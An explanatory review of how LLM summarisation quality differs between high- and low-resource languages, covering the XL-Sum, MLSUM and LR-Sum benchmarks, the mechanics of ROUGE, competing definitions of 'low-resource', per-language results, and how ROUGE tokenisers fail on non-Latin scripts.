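# Performance gaps between high- and low-resource languages in LLM summarisation and text generation

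## What is compared, and on which benchmarks?

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. One model can summarise, translate and answer questions in dozens of languages, but not equally well in all of them. Researchers usually describe this as a gap between high-resource languages, which have a lot of digital text or labelled data, and low-resource languages, which have little.

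News summaries are convenient for measuring the gap because news sites publish summaries of their articles in many languages. Some models that do passably in English score close to zero in another language. A score that low can come from bad writing, a decent summary in the wrong language, or a scoring program that cannot split the language's script into words. Readers need to know what the tests contain and what the scores measure to tell these causes apart.

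### The task, and two ways of getting a model to do it

The model gets a news article and has to return a summary of one or two sentences in the same language. Researchers then compare this with a reference summary, which a person wrote for the same article. An extractive system copies sentences from the article, while an abstractive one may use its own words. The benchmarks below contain mostly abstractive summaries. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example, in which a BBC article describes at some length how Yahoo's patent applications link advertising in e-books to discounts, and the reference summary says only that Yahoo is looking into such adverts to improve its earnings.

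Fine-tuning means further training on the benchmark's own pairs of article and summary. The model is usually mT5, which Google pretrained on text in 101 languages. Hasan and colleagues used a version with 600 million parameters, cut every article to 512 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) and trained it for 35,000 steps on all the languages of their dataset at once. They sampled languages with fewer articles more often than their share of the data, so that English did not dominate the training. After training on so many BBC summaries, the model writes in the BBC's style.

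Zero-shot prompting gives the model only an instruction. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023), an early test of ChatGPT in 34 languages, used this method because most users cannot fine-tune a model of that size and because it resembles how people ordinarily use such models.

The instructions given to models differ between studies. In *LLMs Beyond English*, Lai, Mesgar and Fraser (2024) trained two models for 100 languages, together called xLLMs-100, and tested them on 250 news articles per language. Their prompt presented the article and asked for a summary without specifying a length or language. They ran the test once with the instruction in English and once with it translated into the article's language. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the related task of summarising an English article in other languages, but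 their prompt names the output language.

A comparison between a fine-tuned mT5 and a prompted LLM favours the mT5, which has been trained on the kind of sentence it has to match. The LLM has to infer that the output should be a single sentence, and sometimes which language it should be in. This accounts for part of any difference in their scores.

### XL-Sum

XL-Sum is built from BBC articles, which typically open with a bold paragraph of one or two sentences in which the article's author gives the main story. The BBC offers no archive to download, so Hasan and colleagues built a crawler that started from the BBC's home pages and followed the links. They used the bold paragraph as the summary and the rest as the article.

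Hasan and colleagues used five rules to choose what to keep. The summary had to appear in the first two paragraphs and contain some bold text, and bold and hyperlinked text together had to make up at least 95 per cent of it. All the remaining text except the headline, including picture captions, went into the article, which had to be at least twice as long as the summary. XSum, an older English dataset of BBC articles, used the first line as the summary, but they found that in many articles this line contains details such as the author's name or the date of the last change.

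XL-Sum contains 1,005,292 pairs of BBC articles and summaries in 44 languages, counting Serbian's two scripts as separate languages. The pairs are distributed very unevenly. English has 301,444, Ukrainian comes next with 57,952, Korean has 4,281 and Scottish Gaelic has 1,101. Hasan and colleagues set aside 500 pairs per language for development and 500 for testing, which leaves Scottish Gaelic with 101 for training.

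They also hired professional annotators to check about 250 pairs in each of the ten languages with the most speakers worldwide. Two annotators judged whether each summary conveyed what the article is about, whether it contradicted the article, and whether it contained anything a reader could not infer from the article. The share of summaries that conveyed what the article is about ranged from 84.7 per cent in Spanish to 99.7 per cent in English. The failures were mostly opinion pieces and blog posts, whose bold paragraph does not give the main story. Contradictions were rare, but on average about a third of the summaries contained something that was not in the article, from 25 per cent in Arabic to 43 per cent in Spanish.

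More than three-quarters of those cases were small additions, such as a first name, a job title or an acronym written out in full. One summary has "President-elect Joe Biden", though the article never gives his first name. Such additions limit the score a model can reach by sticking to the article. A model that learned Biden's first name in pretraining can add it, and Hasan and colleagues think this may be why pretrained models do well at the task. If they are right, the benchmark also tests some world knowledge, and a model has presumably learned more of that in the languages that dominate its training text.

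The check covers Bengali but not Amharic, Kyrgyz, Yoruba or most of the other small sets, where errors in the extraction rules could have gone unnoticed. The summaries also differ between languages, even though they come from a single publisher. About 30 per cent of the words in the Hindi summaries do not occur in the article, compared with about 50 per cent in the Arabic ones, so a model that mostly copies will match the Hindi references better.

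### MLSUM and LR-Sum

*MLSUM* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020), which predates XL-Sum by a year, is a similar dataset drawn from five newspapers, one per language: Le Monde for French, the Süddeutsche Zeitung for German, El País for Spanish, Moskovskij Komsomolets for Russian and Internet Haber for Turkish. The reference summary is the short description or highlight that the newspaper publishes with the article. The dataset covers articles from 2010 to 2019 and excludes any with fewer than 50 words or with a summary of fewer than 10.

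MLSUM is split by date, with articles up to 2018 used for training and those from 2019 for validation and testing. This makes the test harder because new topics come up, but it also prevents a model from being tested in Turkish on an event covered in its French training articles. XL-Sum's random split doesn't prevent this.

Scialom and colleagues report more than 1.5 million pairs in the five languages, but the counts in their table add up to about 1.26 million. The total passes 1.5 million only if it includes the English CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which they list for comparison. French has 424,763 pairs, Spanish 290,645, Turkish 273,617, German 242,982 and Russian 27,063.

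MLSUM can show very little about low-resource languages. French, German and Spanish are among the best-resourced languages in the world on almost any measure, Russian is not far behind, and Turkish counts as low-resource only under some of the schemes discussed below. The dataset includes no language with as few resources as Yoruba or Khmer. It can show how a model handles different grammars and two alphabets when text is plentiful, and the Russian data can show what happens when a language with plenty of text has few labelled pairs.

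Differences in style between newspapers affect even that comparison. The Russian reference summaries average 14.6 words and the German ones 30.4. About 31 per cent of the words in the Russian summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 15 per cent in the German ones. A lower score for Russian than for German may therefore reflect the style of the newspaper Moskovskij Komsomolets as much as anything about the Russian language.

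*LR-Sum* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, 2022) was built to cover smaller languages. Its articles come from Voice of America, a broadcaster funded by the US government, whose text is in the public domain and so can be freely redistributed. LR-Sum has 40 languages, including 14 that are not in XL-Sum, such as Albanian, Khmer, Lao and Northern Ndebele. It also adds many articles for many of the languages that the two share, and has almost twice as many in Burmese as XL-Sum.

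The summaries come from a description field on the website, which often repeats the opening of the article or describes Voice of America. Palen-Michel and Lignos discarded descriptions that end in an ellipsis or share more than 85 per cent of their tokens with the first three sentences, and they removed 254 stock phrases by hand. Some near-copies seem to remain. Only about 4 per cent of summary words in the Tibetan set and 6 per cent in the Urdu set do not appear in the article, against 48 per cent in Amharic. The sets range from 38,697 pairs in English to 115 in Tigrinya, and nine languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs have a test set but no training set.

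### How ROUGE scores a summary

Nearly all results on these datasets are ROUGE scores. ROUGE (Lin, 2004) is a family of measures that count the words and word sequences a machine summary shares with a human one. Three of these measures are relevant here.

A sequence of n words is an n-gram. Let c be the number of n-grams in the model's summary, r the number in the reference, and m the number that match. If an n-gram occurs several times, it counts only as often as it does in whichever of the two texts has fewer of it. Then:

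precision P = m / c

recall R = m / r

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (c + r)

This is called ROUGE-1 (R-1) for single words and ROUGE-2 (R-2) for word pairs. For ROUGE-L (R-L), m is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and c and r are the lengths of the two texts in words. Tables mostly give F1 multiplied by 100 and averaged over the test articles.

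Suppose the reference is "the council will close two libraries in march", which has eight words, and a model writes "two libraries will close in march", which has six. All six words match, so precision is 6/6, recall is 6/8 and R-1 is 12/14, or 85.7. The reference has seven word pairs and the model's summary has five. Three of them match ("two libraries", "will close", "in march"), so R-2 is 6/12, or 50.0. The longest common series has four words, for instance "will close in march", so R-L is 8/14, or 57.1. Here is the same summary beside two others, against the same reference:

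| Model's summary | R-1 | R-2 | R-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| two libraries will close in march | 85.7 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| the council will not close two libraries in march | 94.1 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| officials are shutting a pair of libraries this spring | 11.8 | 0.0 | 11.8 |

The false summary gets the highest score, and the reasonable paraphrase gets almost nothing. A correct German summary would get zero on all three measures. These effects partly average out over hundreds of articles, but the toy example shows that the scores measure agreement in wording with one person's sentence. This is also why good scores are far below 100. Hasan and colleagues regard an English R-2 of about 15 from their fine-tuned mT5 as close to the 2021 state of the art.

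XL-Sum, MLSUM and LR-Sum have only one reference summary per article, which makes ROUGE scores even less reliable. *ROUGE* describes comparison with multiple human summaries, and an early series of English test sets supplied several per article. Scialom and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ROUGE tracks human judgement markedly less well with a single reference. Calculating ROUGE also requires a program to tell where words begin and end, which it cannot do in some scripts without help.

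### What counts as a low-resource language

"Low-resource" has no fixed meaning. Massoud and Ahmadi's *ABAQUS* (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, and found 4,789 papers that describe a language as "low-resource" or something similar. These papers apply the label to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers and found definitions based on politics and money, the number of speakers and experts, data and tools, and how much say a community has over the technology. Papers that used data as the criterion meant different kinds of data. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8 per cent, whereas a lack of online text accounted for 6.9 per cent.

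Definitions of "low-resource" in summarisation research are narrower, but they still differ. Hasan and colleagues suggest that a language is low-resource if it has fewer than 15,000 training pairs in their own dataset, XL-Sum. About two-thirds of the dataset's 44 languages meet this definition. One is Japanese, with 7,585 pairs in total, which they include alongside Amharic and Swahili in their experiment on low-resource training. French, with 9,100 pairs, also counts as low-resource, while Urdu, with 40,714, does not.

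A second measure is the total amount of datasets and text available in a language. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, counted the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, and sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes, from 0 to 5. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, French and Japanese. Korean is in class 4. Class 0, for languages with practically no data, has 2,191, or 88 per cent of the total. Ryu and colleagues build on this and call classes 4 and 5 high, class 3 middle and classes 1 and 2 low. Their list differs slightly from its source. It labels Ukrainian "high" and Hungarian "mid", whereas Joshi and colleagues give Ukrainian as an example of class 3 and Hungarian of class 4.

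Other studies classify languages by their share of the text that models learn from. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) uses Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and calls a language high-resource above 1 per cent, medium above 0.1, low above 0.01 and extremely low below that. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) also uses Common Crawl, but with a single threshold of 0.1 per cent, which makes Tamil (86.7 million speakers) low-resource and Italian (66.8 million) high-resource. *Beyond English* (2025) uses the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and sets thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, ten times lower than the top two in *ChatGPT Beyond English*. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, use the same GPT-3 counts with one threshold of 0.1 per cent, but treat Arabic as high-resource even though it falls below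 the threshold, partly because they could find Arabic-speaking annotators.

A language's share of text depends heavily on which corpus is measured. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Turkish at 0.99 per cent of Common Crawl and calls it a medium-resource language, but Turkish makes up only 0.06 per cent of GPT-3's training data. English takes up 92.6 per cent of that data, against about 46 per cent of Common Crawl, which leaves smaller shares for other languages. Even Chinese, at 0.099 per cent of GPT-3's data, just misses the top class in *Beyond English*.

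The table shows where three languages end up. A dash means that the study does not include the language.

| Scheme | What it counts | "Low" means | Japanese | Korean | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | training pairs in XL-Sum | under 15,000 | low | low | not low |
| Lai and colleagues, XL-Sum results | in effect, pairs in XL-Sum | under about 5,700 | medium | low | high |
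| Ryu and colleagues, after Joshi and colleagues | labelled datasets and Wikipedia pages | classes 1 and 2 | high | high | high |
| *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* | share of Common Crawl | under 0.1% | high | high | – |
| *Beyond English* | share of GPT-3's training tokens | under 0.01% | high | medium | medium |
| Mondshine and colleagues | share of GPT-3's training tokens | under 0.1% | high | – | low |

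Studies differ on whether Korean and Turkish are low-, medium- or high-resource languages. Lai and colleagues class Korean as low-resource in their XL-Sum results but high-resource in their translation results, where they follow a different classification. They class Tamil, Urdu and Marathi higher for XL-Sum than for translation.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the schemes suit different experiments. The number of training pairs matters for fine-tuning. With about 3,300 Korean pairs, a fine-tuned model has little to learn from, however much Korean there is on the web. The number should hardly matter for zero-shot prompting, where the model trains on none of the pairs and depends on its pretraining text. Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned, so grouping languages by dataset size suits their experiment. Lai and colleagues also grouped languages by dataset size, although they used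 prompting. Their "high" group in XL-Sum therefore contains Marathi, Pashto and Tamil, which have little text in most pretraining collections. The group's average is probably lower than it would be for languages with plentiful text, which makes the gap between "high" and "low" look smaller than it should.

Massoud and Ahmadi propose replacing classes with an index that scores each of 8,168 languages from 0 to 100. The score combines a language's presence in large text collections, models and benchmarks with the grammars, dictionaries and translated texts that exist for it. Nearly three-quarters of the languages score below 10. The index avoids the need to choose cutoffs between classes, though researchers can still disagree about what it should count. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared the index with performance on five tasks, none of which was summarisation, different components predicted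 performance on different tasks. They recommend using the combined score as an overview, not to predict performance on any one task.

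## How far do summarisation scores differ between languages?

Most per-language scores on XL-Sum and MLSUM are for models from 2020 to 2024. The oldest are for fine-tuned models, which score about four times as high in their best language as in their worst. The amount of text available in a language is a surprisingly poor predictor of its score between these extremes. Prompted models mostly score lower, and in a few languages they score close to zero.

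### Fine-tuned models on XL-Sum

Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on all of XL-Sum at once and reported its scores in the ten languages with the most speakers. ROUGE-2 ranged from 11.43 in Bengali to 16.70 in Indonesian, which scored higher than French (15.94), Chinese (15.23) and English (15.18). Portuguese (11.62) and Spanish (12.14) scored only slightly higher than Bengali, although both have far more text on the web.

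Scores vary much more across four languages with smaller training sets: 6.34 for Amharic, 8.20 for Azerbaijani, 18.16 for Swahili and 23.34 for Japanese. The model scores higher in Swahili than in English, although Swahili makes up less than 0.01 per cent of Common Crawl.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the low Amharic and Azerbaijani scores mainly to the number of training pairs, roughly 4,000 and 6,000. That can't fully explain the scores, because Japanese has only about 250 more pairs than Azerbaijani and scores nearly three times as high. Some of the gap may come from the scoring rather than the summaries. Hasan and colleagues had no reliable stemmer (a program that strips word endings so that "library" and "libraries" count as a match) for Amharic or Azerbaijani, and they suspect that the program they used to split Japanese into words inflates its score.

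They also trained a separate model on each of five languages, to see how much the multilingual training helped. It helped every time:

| Language | R-2, trained on this language alone | R-2, trained on all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 5.12 | 6.34 |
| Azerbaijani | 6.94 | 8.20 |
| Bengali | 9.50 | 11.43 |
| Swahili | 15.97 | 18.16 |
| Japanese | 21.35 | 23.34 |

The gain from multilingual training is about two points or less, but that is nearly a quarter of the score for Amharic and only about 9 per cent for Japanese. Hasan and colleagues think that related languages help each other. That can't explain the Japanese gain, because XL-Sum has no close relative of Japanese. A simpler possibility is that the BBC writes its summaries in much the same way in every language, so a model can learn the format from any of them. The models also differed in more than their data. The multilingual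 model trained for four days on eight graphics processors, while each single-language model trained on one, for six to ten passes over a small dataset.

### Baselines on MLSUM

Scialom and colleagues trained a separate model for each newspaper. They also tried one model for all the languages and saw no significant difference, perhaps because each MLSUM newspaper has its own style and all but the Russian one have more than 200,000 training pairs.

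The very simple methods in their table are the most useful for comparing languages. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the article. The oracle uses the reference summary to choose the article sentences that give the best ROUGE-L, so its score is roughly the highest that copying whole sentences can achieve. The pointer-generator is a neural network without pretraining that can copy words from the article, and M-BERT is a model that Google pretrained on text in many languages. The English articles are from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset.

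| Language | Training pairs | Lead-3 R-L | Pointer-generator R-L | M-BERT R-L | Oracle R-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 220,887 | 33.09 | 35.08 | 42.01 | 52.3 |
| English | 287,096 | 35.2 | 33.32 | 35.41 | 53.6 |
| Turkish | 249,277 | 28.9 | 32.59 | 32.94 | 45.78 |
| French | 392,876 | 19.69 | 23.58 | 25.09 | 37.69 |
| Spanish | 266,367 | 13.7 | 17.67 | 20.44 | 35.78 |
| Russian | 25,556 | 5.94 | 5.71 | 9.48 | 29.80 |

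French has the most training pairs but ranks fourth. Turkish, which has the least web text of the six, scores well above French and Spanish. METEOR, a second overlap measure that gives more weight to recall, produces nearly the same order, with Turkish almost level with German (26.26 against 26.47).

Lead-3 copies an article's first three sentences and uses no knowledge of any language, yet its scores vary almost as much between languages as M-BERT's. So a large part of the difference between German and Spanish comes from the newspapers, because article openings resemble the summaries much more closely in the Süddeutsche Zeitung than in El País. M-BERT's gain over Lead-3 is a fairer measure of the model's own contribution. It is 8.9 points in German, 6.7 in Spanish, 5.4 in French, 4.0 in Turkish, 3.5 in Russian and only 0.2 in English.

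Russian is the only language where a shortage of labelled data looks like a cause of low scores. Scialom and colleagues blame both that shortage and the style of the Russian summaries. Pretraining raised the Russian score by 66 per cent over the pointer-generator, compared with 20 per cent in German and 1 per cent in Turkish, as expected if the pointer-generator had too few Russian examples to learn from. But Lead-3, which needs no training data, scores only 5.94 on Russian, so the style of the summaries must matter too.

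A low score can also come from a method tuned on English. TextRank, which needs no training, picks an article's most central sentences. Its ROUGE-L is 28.61 in English, 21.5 in Turkish, 13.26 in German and 9.5 in Spanish. It comes close to or beats the pointer-generator on English datasets, but scores 37 to 65 per cent as high in the five other languages. Scialom and colleagues suspect that TextRank's default settings suit English.

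Picking words at random from the article scores between 10 and 13 ROUGE-L in every language except Russian, where it scores 6.7. A score of around 10 on this dataset is therefore little or no better than chance.

### ChatGPT on XL-Sum in 2023

*ChatGPT Beyond English* is the most detailed early test of a prompted model on XL-Sum. It covers 12 languages, with test sets ranging from 500 articles (Kyrgyz) to 11,535 (English). For a French article, the prompt asked ChatGPT to summarise "this French text" and to write the output in French, because ChatGPT might otherwise answer in English. The prompt didn't mention length. ChatGPT produced the summaries between 1 March and 5 April 2023. The paper compares ChatGPT's scores with published ones for mT5-XXL, the largest mT5 model, fine-tuned on XL-Sum.

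The table gives the results with the instruction in English. Lengths are average character counts. The table omits the Chinese lengths because the two results tables in *ChatGPT Beyond English* give conflicting values for them.

| Language | Reference length | ChatGPT's length | "Success (%)" | ChatGPT R-L | mT5-XXL R-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 126 | 612 | 99 | 13.38 | 32.51 |
| Russian | 182 | 523 | 96 | 12.83 | 28.48 |
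| Chinese | – | – | 98 | 15.27 | 33.54 |
| French | 147 | 601 | 99 | 14.12 | 34.12 |
| Spanish | 163 | 720 | 99 | 11.97 | 27.40 |
| Turkish | 165 | 611 | 99 | 10.87 | 30.80 |
| Arabic | 143 | 397 | 95 | 13.64 | 32.00 |
| Thai | 218 | 276 | 59 | 11.51 | 30.59 |
| Hindi | 137 | 295 | 82 | 14.21 | 36.88 |
| Bengali | 148 | 176 | 42 | 4.65 | 34.19 |
| Burmese | 202 | 119 | 43 | 8.85 | 41.40 |
| Kyrgyz | 188 | 438 | 87 | 4.16 | 26.48 |

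mT5-XXL wins everywhere, with more than twice ChatGPT's score in English and more than seven times in Bengali. It also varies much less between languages. Its best language is Burmese, with 0.0126 per cent of Common Crawl, and its worst is Kyrgyz, which is less than a point behind Spanish. So these languages are not impossible to score well in, at least for a model that has trained on the benchmark's summaries.

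ChatGPT's summaries are far too long, and the English ones are almost five times the length of the BBC's. F1 is 2m / (c + r), and here c is about 4.9 times r, so even a summary that contained every word of the reference in the right order would score only 2r / 5.9r, or about 34. mT5-XXL scored 32.51, so however good ChatGPT's English summaries were, it could hardly have matched that score without making them shorter.

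The penalty also differs between languages. The Arabic summaries are 2.8 times as long as their references, so the same calculation gives them a maximum score of about 53. Dividing each language's score by its maximum gives ChatGPT's recall, which is about 39 per cent in English, 36 in French, 32 in Spanish, 26 in Turkish and Arabic and 25 in Russian. These estimates are rough because they are based on averages and count characters instead of words.

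*ChatGPT Beyond English* lists summarisation among the tasks that ChatGPT does better in English than in other languages, but the ROUGE-L scores don't support this. Chinese, Hindi, French and Arabic all score higher than English. The recall estimates do put English first, but recall favours ChatGPT's longest answers because they have more chances to match the reference's words, while F1 lowers the score of those answers. Without summaries of equal length, it is hard to tell how far ahead English is.

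The "Success (%)" column gives the share of requests that returned a non-empty response, regardless of whether the summary was good or in the right language. More than half of the Bengali and Burmese requests came back empty. *ChatGPT Beyond English* treats the empty responses as part of the explanation for the low scores, which implies that they counted as zero, though it doesn't say so explicitly. If they did count as zero, the average over the requests that ChatGPT answered would be about 11 in Bengali, 20 in Thai and 21 in Burmese. Bengali would then be level with Turkish, and Burmese and Thai would be well above English.

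Empty responses, which are a separate problem from poor summaries, follow script more closely than resource level. ChatGPT answered 87 per cent of requests in Kyrgyz, which has less web text than any other language in the table, but 59 per cent in Thai, which the study classes as medium-resource. This may be because its tokeniser split Thai, Bengali and Burmese text into many more tokens than Latin or Cyrillic text, so long articles exceeded the request length limit.

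This leaves Kyrgyz as the clearest failure. Most requests got an answer, and the answers were 2.3 times as long as the references, a smaller excess than in Russian or Turkish, but ROUGE-L is only 4.16. Bad writing, answers in the wrong language or the scoring could each be responsible, and the table doesn't show which.

Small differences in score between languages mean little. *ChatGPT Beyond English* repeated the test with the instruction translated into the article's language, which should have changed nothing for English. But the English score rose from 13.38 to 14.48 and the average summary length fell from 612 to 524 characters, so something else must have differed between the runs. Scores in some other languages fell by far too much to dismiss in this way, reaching 2.94 in Hindi, 1.39 in Bengali and 0.44 in Burmese. Answers in the wrong language can produce such near-zero scores.

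### Models since 2023

More recent per-language scores are scarce. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) gives scores for three open models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral's Mixtral, Meta's Llama 3, and Aya-101, an mT5 that Cohere's research lab trained to follow instructions in 101 languages. The next table puts its scores for seven XL-Sum languages beside the older models' R-2 scores. The years are those of the studies, and a dash marks a missing score.

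| Script | Language | mT5, fine-tuned (2021) | ChatGPT (2023) | Mixtral (2025) | Llama 3 (2025) | Aya-101 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | English | 15.18 | 5.52 | – | – | – |
| Latin | French | 15.94 | 7.09 | – | – | – |
| Latin | Spanish | 12.14 | 4.44 | – | – | – |
| Latin | Portuguese | 11.62 | – | – | – | – |
| Latin | Indonesian | 16.70 | – | – | – | – |
| Latin | Turkish | – | 4.54 | – | – | – |
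| Latin | Azerbaijani | 8.20 | – | – | – | – |
| Latin | Swahili | 18.16 | – | – | – | – |
| Latin | Igbo | – | – | 8.31 | 14.00 | 19.44 |
| Latin | Scottish Gaelic | – | – | 9.63 | 11.96 | 16.24 |
| Latin | Somali | – | – | 6.47 | 9.58 | 11.35 |
| Latin | Oromo | – | – | 5.83 | 8.28 | 9.37 |
| Cyrillic | Russian | 13.47 | 5.13 | – | – | – |
| Cyrillic | Kyrgyz | – | 1.47 | – | – | – |
| Arabic | Arabic | 13.74 | 5.36 | – | – | – |
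| Arabic | Pashto | – | – | 5.23 | 14.31 | 19.38 |
| Devanagari | Hindi | 13.55 | 5.63 | – | – | – |
| Bengali | Bengali | 11.43 | 1.63 | – | – | – |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | – | – | 2.00 | 9.05 | 16.06 |
| Burmese | Burmese | – | 6.32 | 3.33 | 5.86 | 17.30 |
| Thai | Thai | – | 5.35 | – | – | – |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | 6.34 | – | – | – | – |
| Chinese | Chinese | 15.23 | 5.31 | – | – | – |
| Japanese | Japanese | 23.34 | – | – | – | – |

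The table is safer to read down the columns than across the rows, because the studies differ in their prompts and test articles. Llama 3 beats Mixtral in all seven languages, and in Sinhala its R-2 is more than four times as high. Part of the improvement comes from Llama 3 writing in the target language more often. A language identifier found English in 59 per cent of Mixtral's Sinhala summaries and 16 per cent of Llama 3's. In Burmese, Llama 3's worst language, the share was still 39 per cent.

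Aya-101 again scores higher in every language, and its R-2 in Igbo and Pashto is above the fine-tuned mT5's in English. These scores don't establish that a model built for many languages closes the gap, because Aya-101 was trained on a large collection of tasks in many languages, which may have included news summaries much like these. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) warn in *AfroBench* that developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to rule out overlap with the tests.

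AfroBench's XL-Sum results contradict the ranking above. Ojo and colleagues tried three prompts on XL-Sum's African languages, kept the best one for each model and scored the summaries with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to measure how similar words are, so a synonym can count as a partial match. Aya-101 scored 52.4 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 66.2. Yet Aya-101 is ahead of Llama 3 on ROUGE in Igbo, Oromo and Somali, which are all among these languages. The models' sizes and prompts may explain some of this difference, and so may the choice of metric.

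The leading models in AfroBench have similar BERTScores: 67.6 for Llama 3.1 70B, 66.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 66.5 for GPT-4o. AfriTeVa V2, a smaller model for African languages that Ojo and colleagues fine-tuned on the training pairs, scored 72.3. BERTScore has a narrow range in practice, and even Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models they tested, scored 46.9, so the difference is larger than it looks beside the ROUGE gaps of 2023. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 1.5 Pro to 70.4 and GPT-4o to 67.9, so part of their gap to the fine-tuned model probably arose because the original prompt did not show what a BBC summary looks like. The same examples lowered Gemma 2 27B from 66.4 to 55.5.

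Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, built a benchmark of African languages called Sahara. Its summarisation task combines ten XL-Sum languages, among them Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Yoruba, with extra articles in Hausa, Swahili and Ndebele that they collected from the BBC and Voice of America. They gave 13 models a few worked examples and then 600 test items for the task as a whole, which would be about 60 per language if the sample were even. These are the pooled ROUGE-L scores:

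| Model | Parameters | R-L |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 14.69 |
| Aya 23 | 35 billion | 14.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 13.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 12.35 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 11.18 |
| Command R+ | 104 billion | 11.01 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9.98 |
| Aya 23 | 8 billion | 9.56 |
| Phi-3.5 | 3.8 billion | 9.13 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.10 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 7.55 |
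| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 2.00 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2.00 |

GPT-4o is probably not worse at African languages than a Llama with 3 billion parameters, despite their summarisation scores. It isn't worse on the other Sahara tasks. On translation, GPT-4o scores 9.99, the small Llama 7.31 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 18.34. The summarisation scores probably depend a good deal on how long the summaries are and how much they copy. The two Gemma models that scored exactly 2.00 may have failed for a technical reason, since the larger Gemma model came first.

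Adebara and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models struggle to write in African languages, since most of Claude's scores on their generation tasks are below 15. These scores are weak evidence about summarisation. A ROUGE-L of 12 would be poor for a fine-tuned model, but ChatGPT scored about the same in English in 2023. Sahara has no English summaries for comparison, and its published results include neither a ROUGE score for each language nor the length of the summaries.

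*Cetvel* (2025), a benchmark for Turkish, gives scores on both datasets. Aya-Expanse 32B, a later Cohere model, scores 21.4 on XL-Sum and 30.1 on MLSUM. Llama 3.3 70B scores 16.3 and 28.1, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 15.7 and 23.7. Every model scores between 8 and 15 points higher on MLSUM, although only the publisher of the articles differs. Lead-3's high score on the Turkish MLSUM articles suggests that a model can do well there by staying close to the opening of the article, which may explain the difference. ChatGPT's scores in English and Turkish in 2023 were only 2.5 points apart, so a gap between two languages tested on different news sources could easily be due to the sources.

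No per-language scores on XL-Sum or MLSUM seem to exist for the leading models of 2026. Ojo and colleagues have added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to a smaller version of AfroBench, but that version leaves out summarisation. The nearest recent results are for summaries of English material in other languages, and they are mixed. *VoxSumm* (2026), which uses spoken news, reports almost the same score for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Amharic (0.716) as in French (0.715) when the prompt contains no examples, while Qwen3-Omni scores lower in Amharic (0.637) than in French (0.684). Ryu and colleagues found that the R-1 of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, falls from 40.3 in English to 26.6 in Turkish when the model writes an English summary and then translates it. Neither study used XL-Sum or MLSUM articles, so we can't tell from them whether newer models have closed the gaps in the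 tables above.

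## Can ROUGE scores be compared across languages and scripts?

Nearly every score in the tables above is a ROUGE score, which depends on both the summary and the program that splits the summary and its reference into words. Studies use different programs, and one of the most widely used works properly only for English. In Arabic or Hindi, it can cause a perfect summary to score zero. Other programs avoid this problem but still bias scores towards some languages.

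### How a perfect summary can score zero

Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation* is a free package that reproduces the results of the original ROUGE program. Hugging Face, whose software many researchers use to run and test models, built its own ROUGE function on this package. A reply in the company's forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?* confirms that the function also uses Google's default tokeniser.

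The default tokeniser puts the text into lower case, replaces everything except the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9 with spaces, and splits the rest at the spaces. Other packages have copied this rule, and OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*, adapted from the torchmetrics package, contains it too. The rule turns Arabic, Hindi or Georgian text into blank space. OpenMMLab's code returns zero whenever either text is empty, so even a reference summary in one of these scripts would get zero when scored against itself.

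A user of the Hugging Face forum ran into this with two short greetings and posted them under the title *ROUGE score problem*. The prediction is "as-salamu alaykum kayfa haluk" in Latin letters, which means "peace be upon you, how are you". The reference has one more word in the middle, "sadiqi" (my friend). The software returned 0.0 on every measure. Counting by hand gives very different results:

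| Measure | Units in prediction | Units in reference | Matches | F1 by hand | F1 from the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.0 |
| R-2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.0 |
| R-L | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.0 |

The matching pairs are "as-salamu alaykum" and "kayfa haluk". The prediction's third pair, "alaykum kayfa", does not match because "sadiqi" comes between those two words in the reference.

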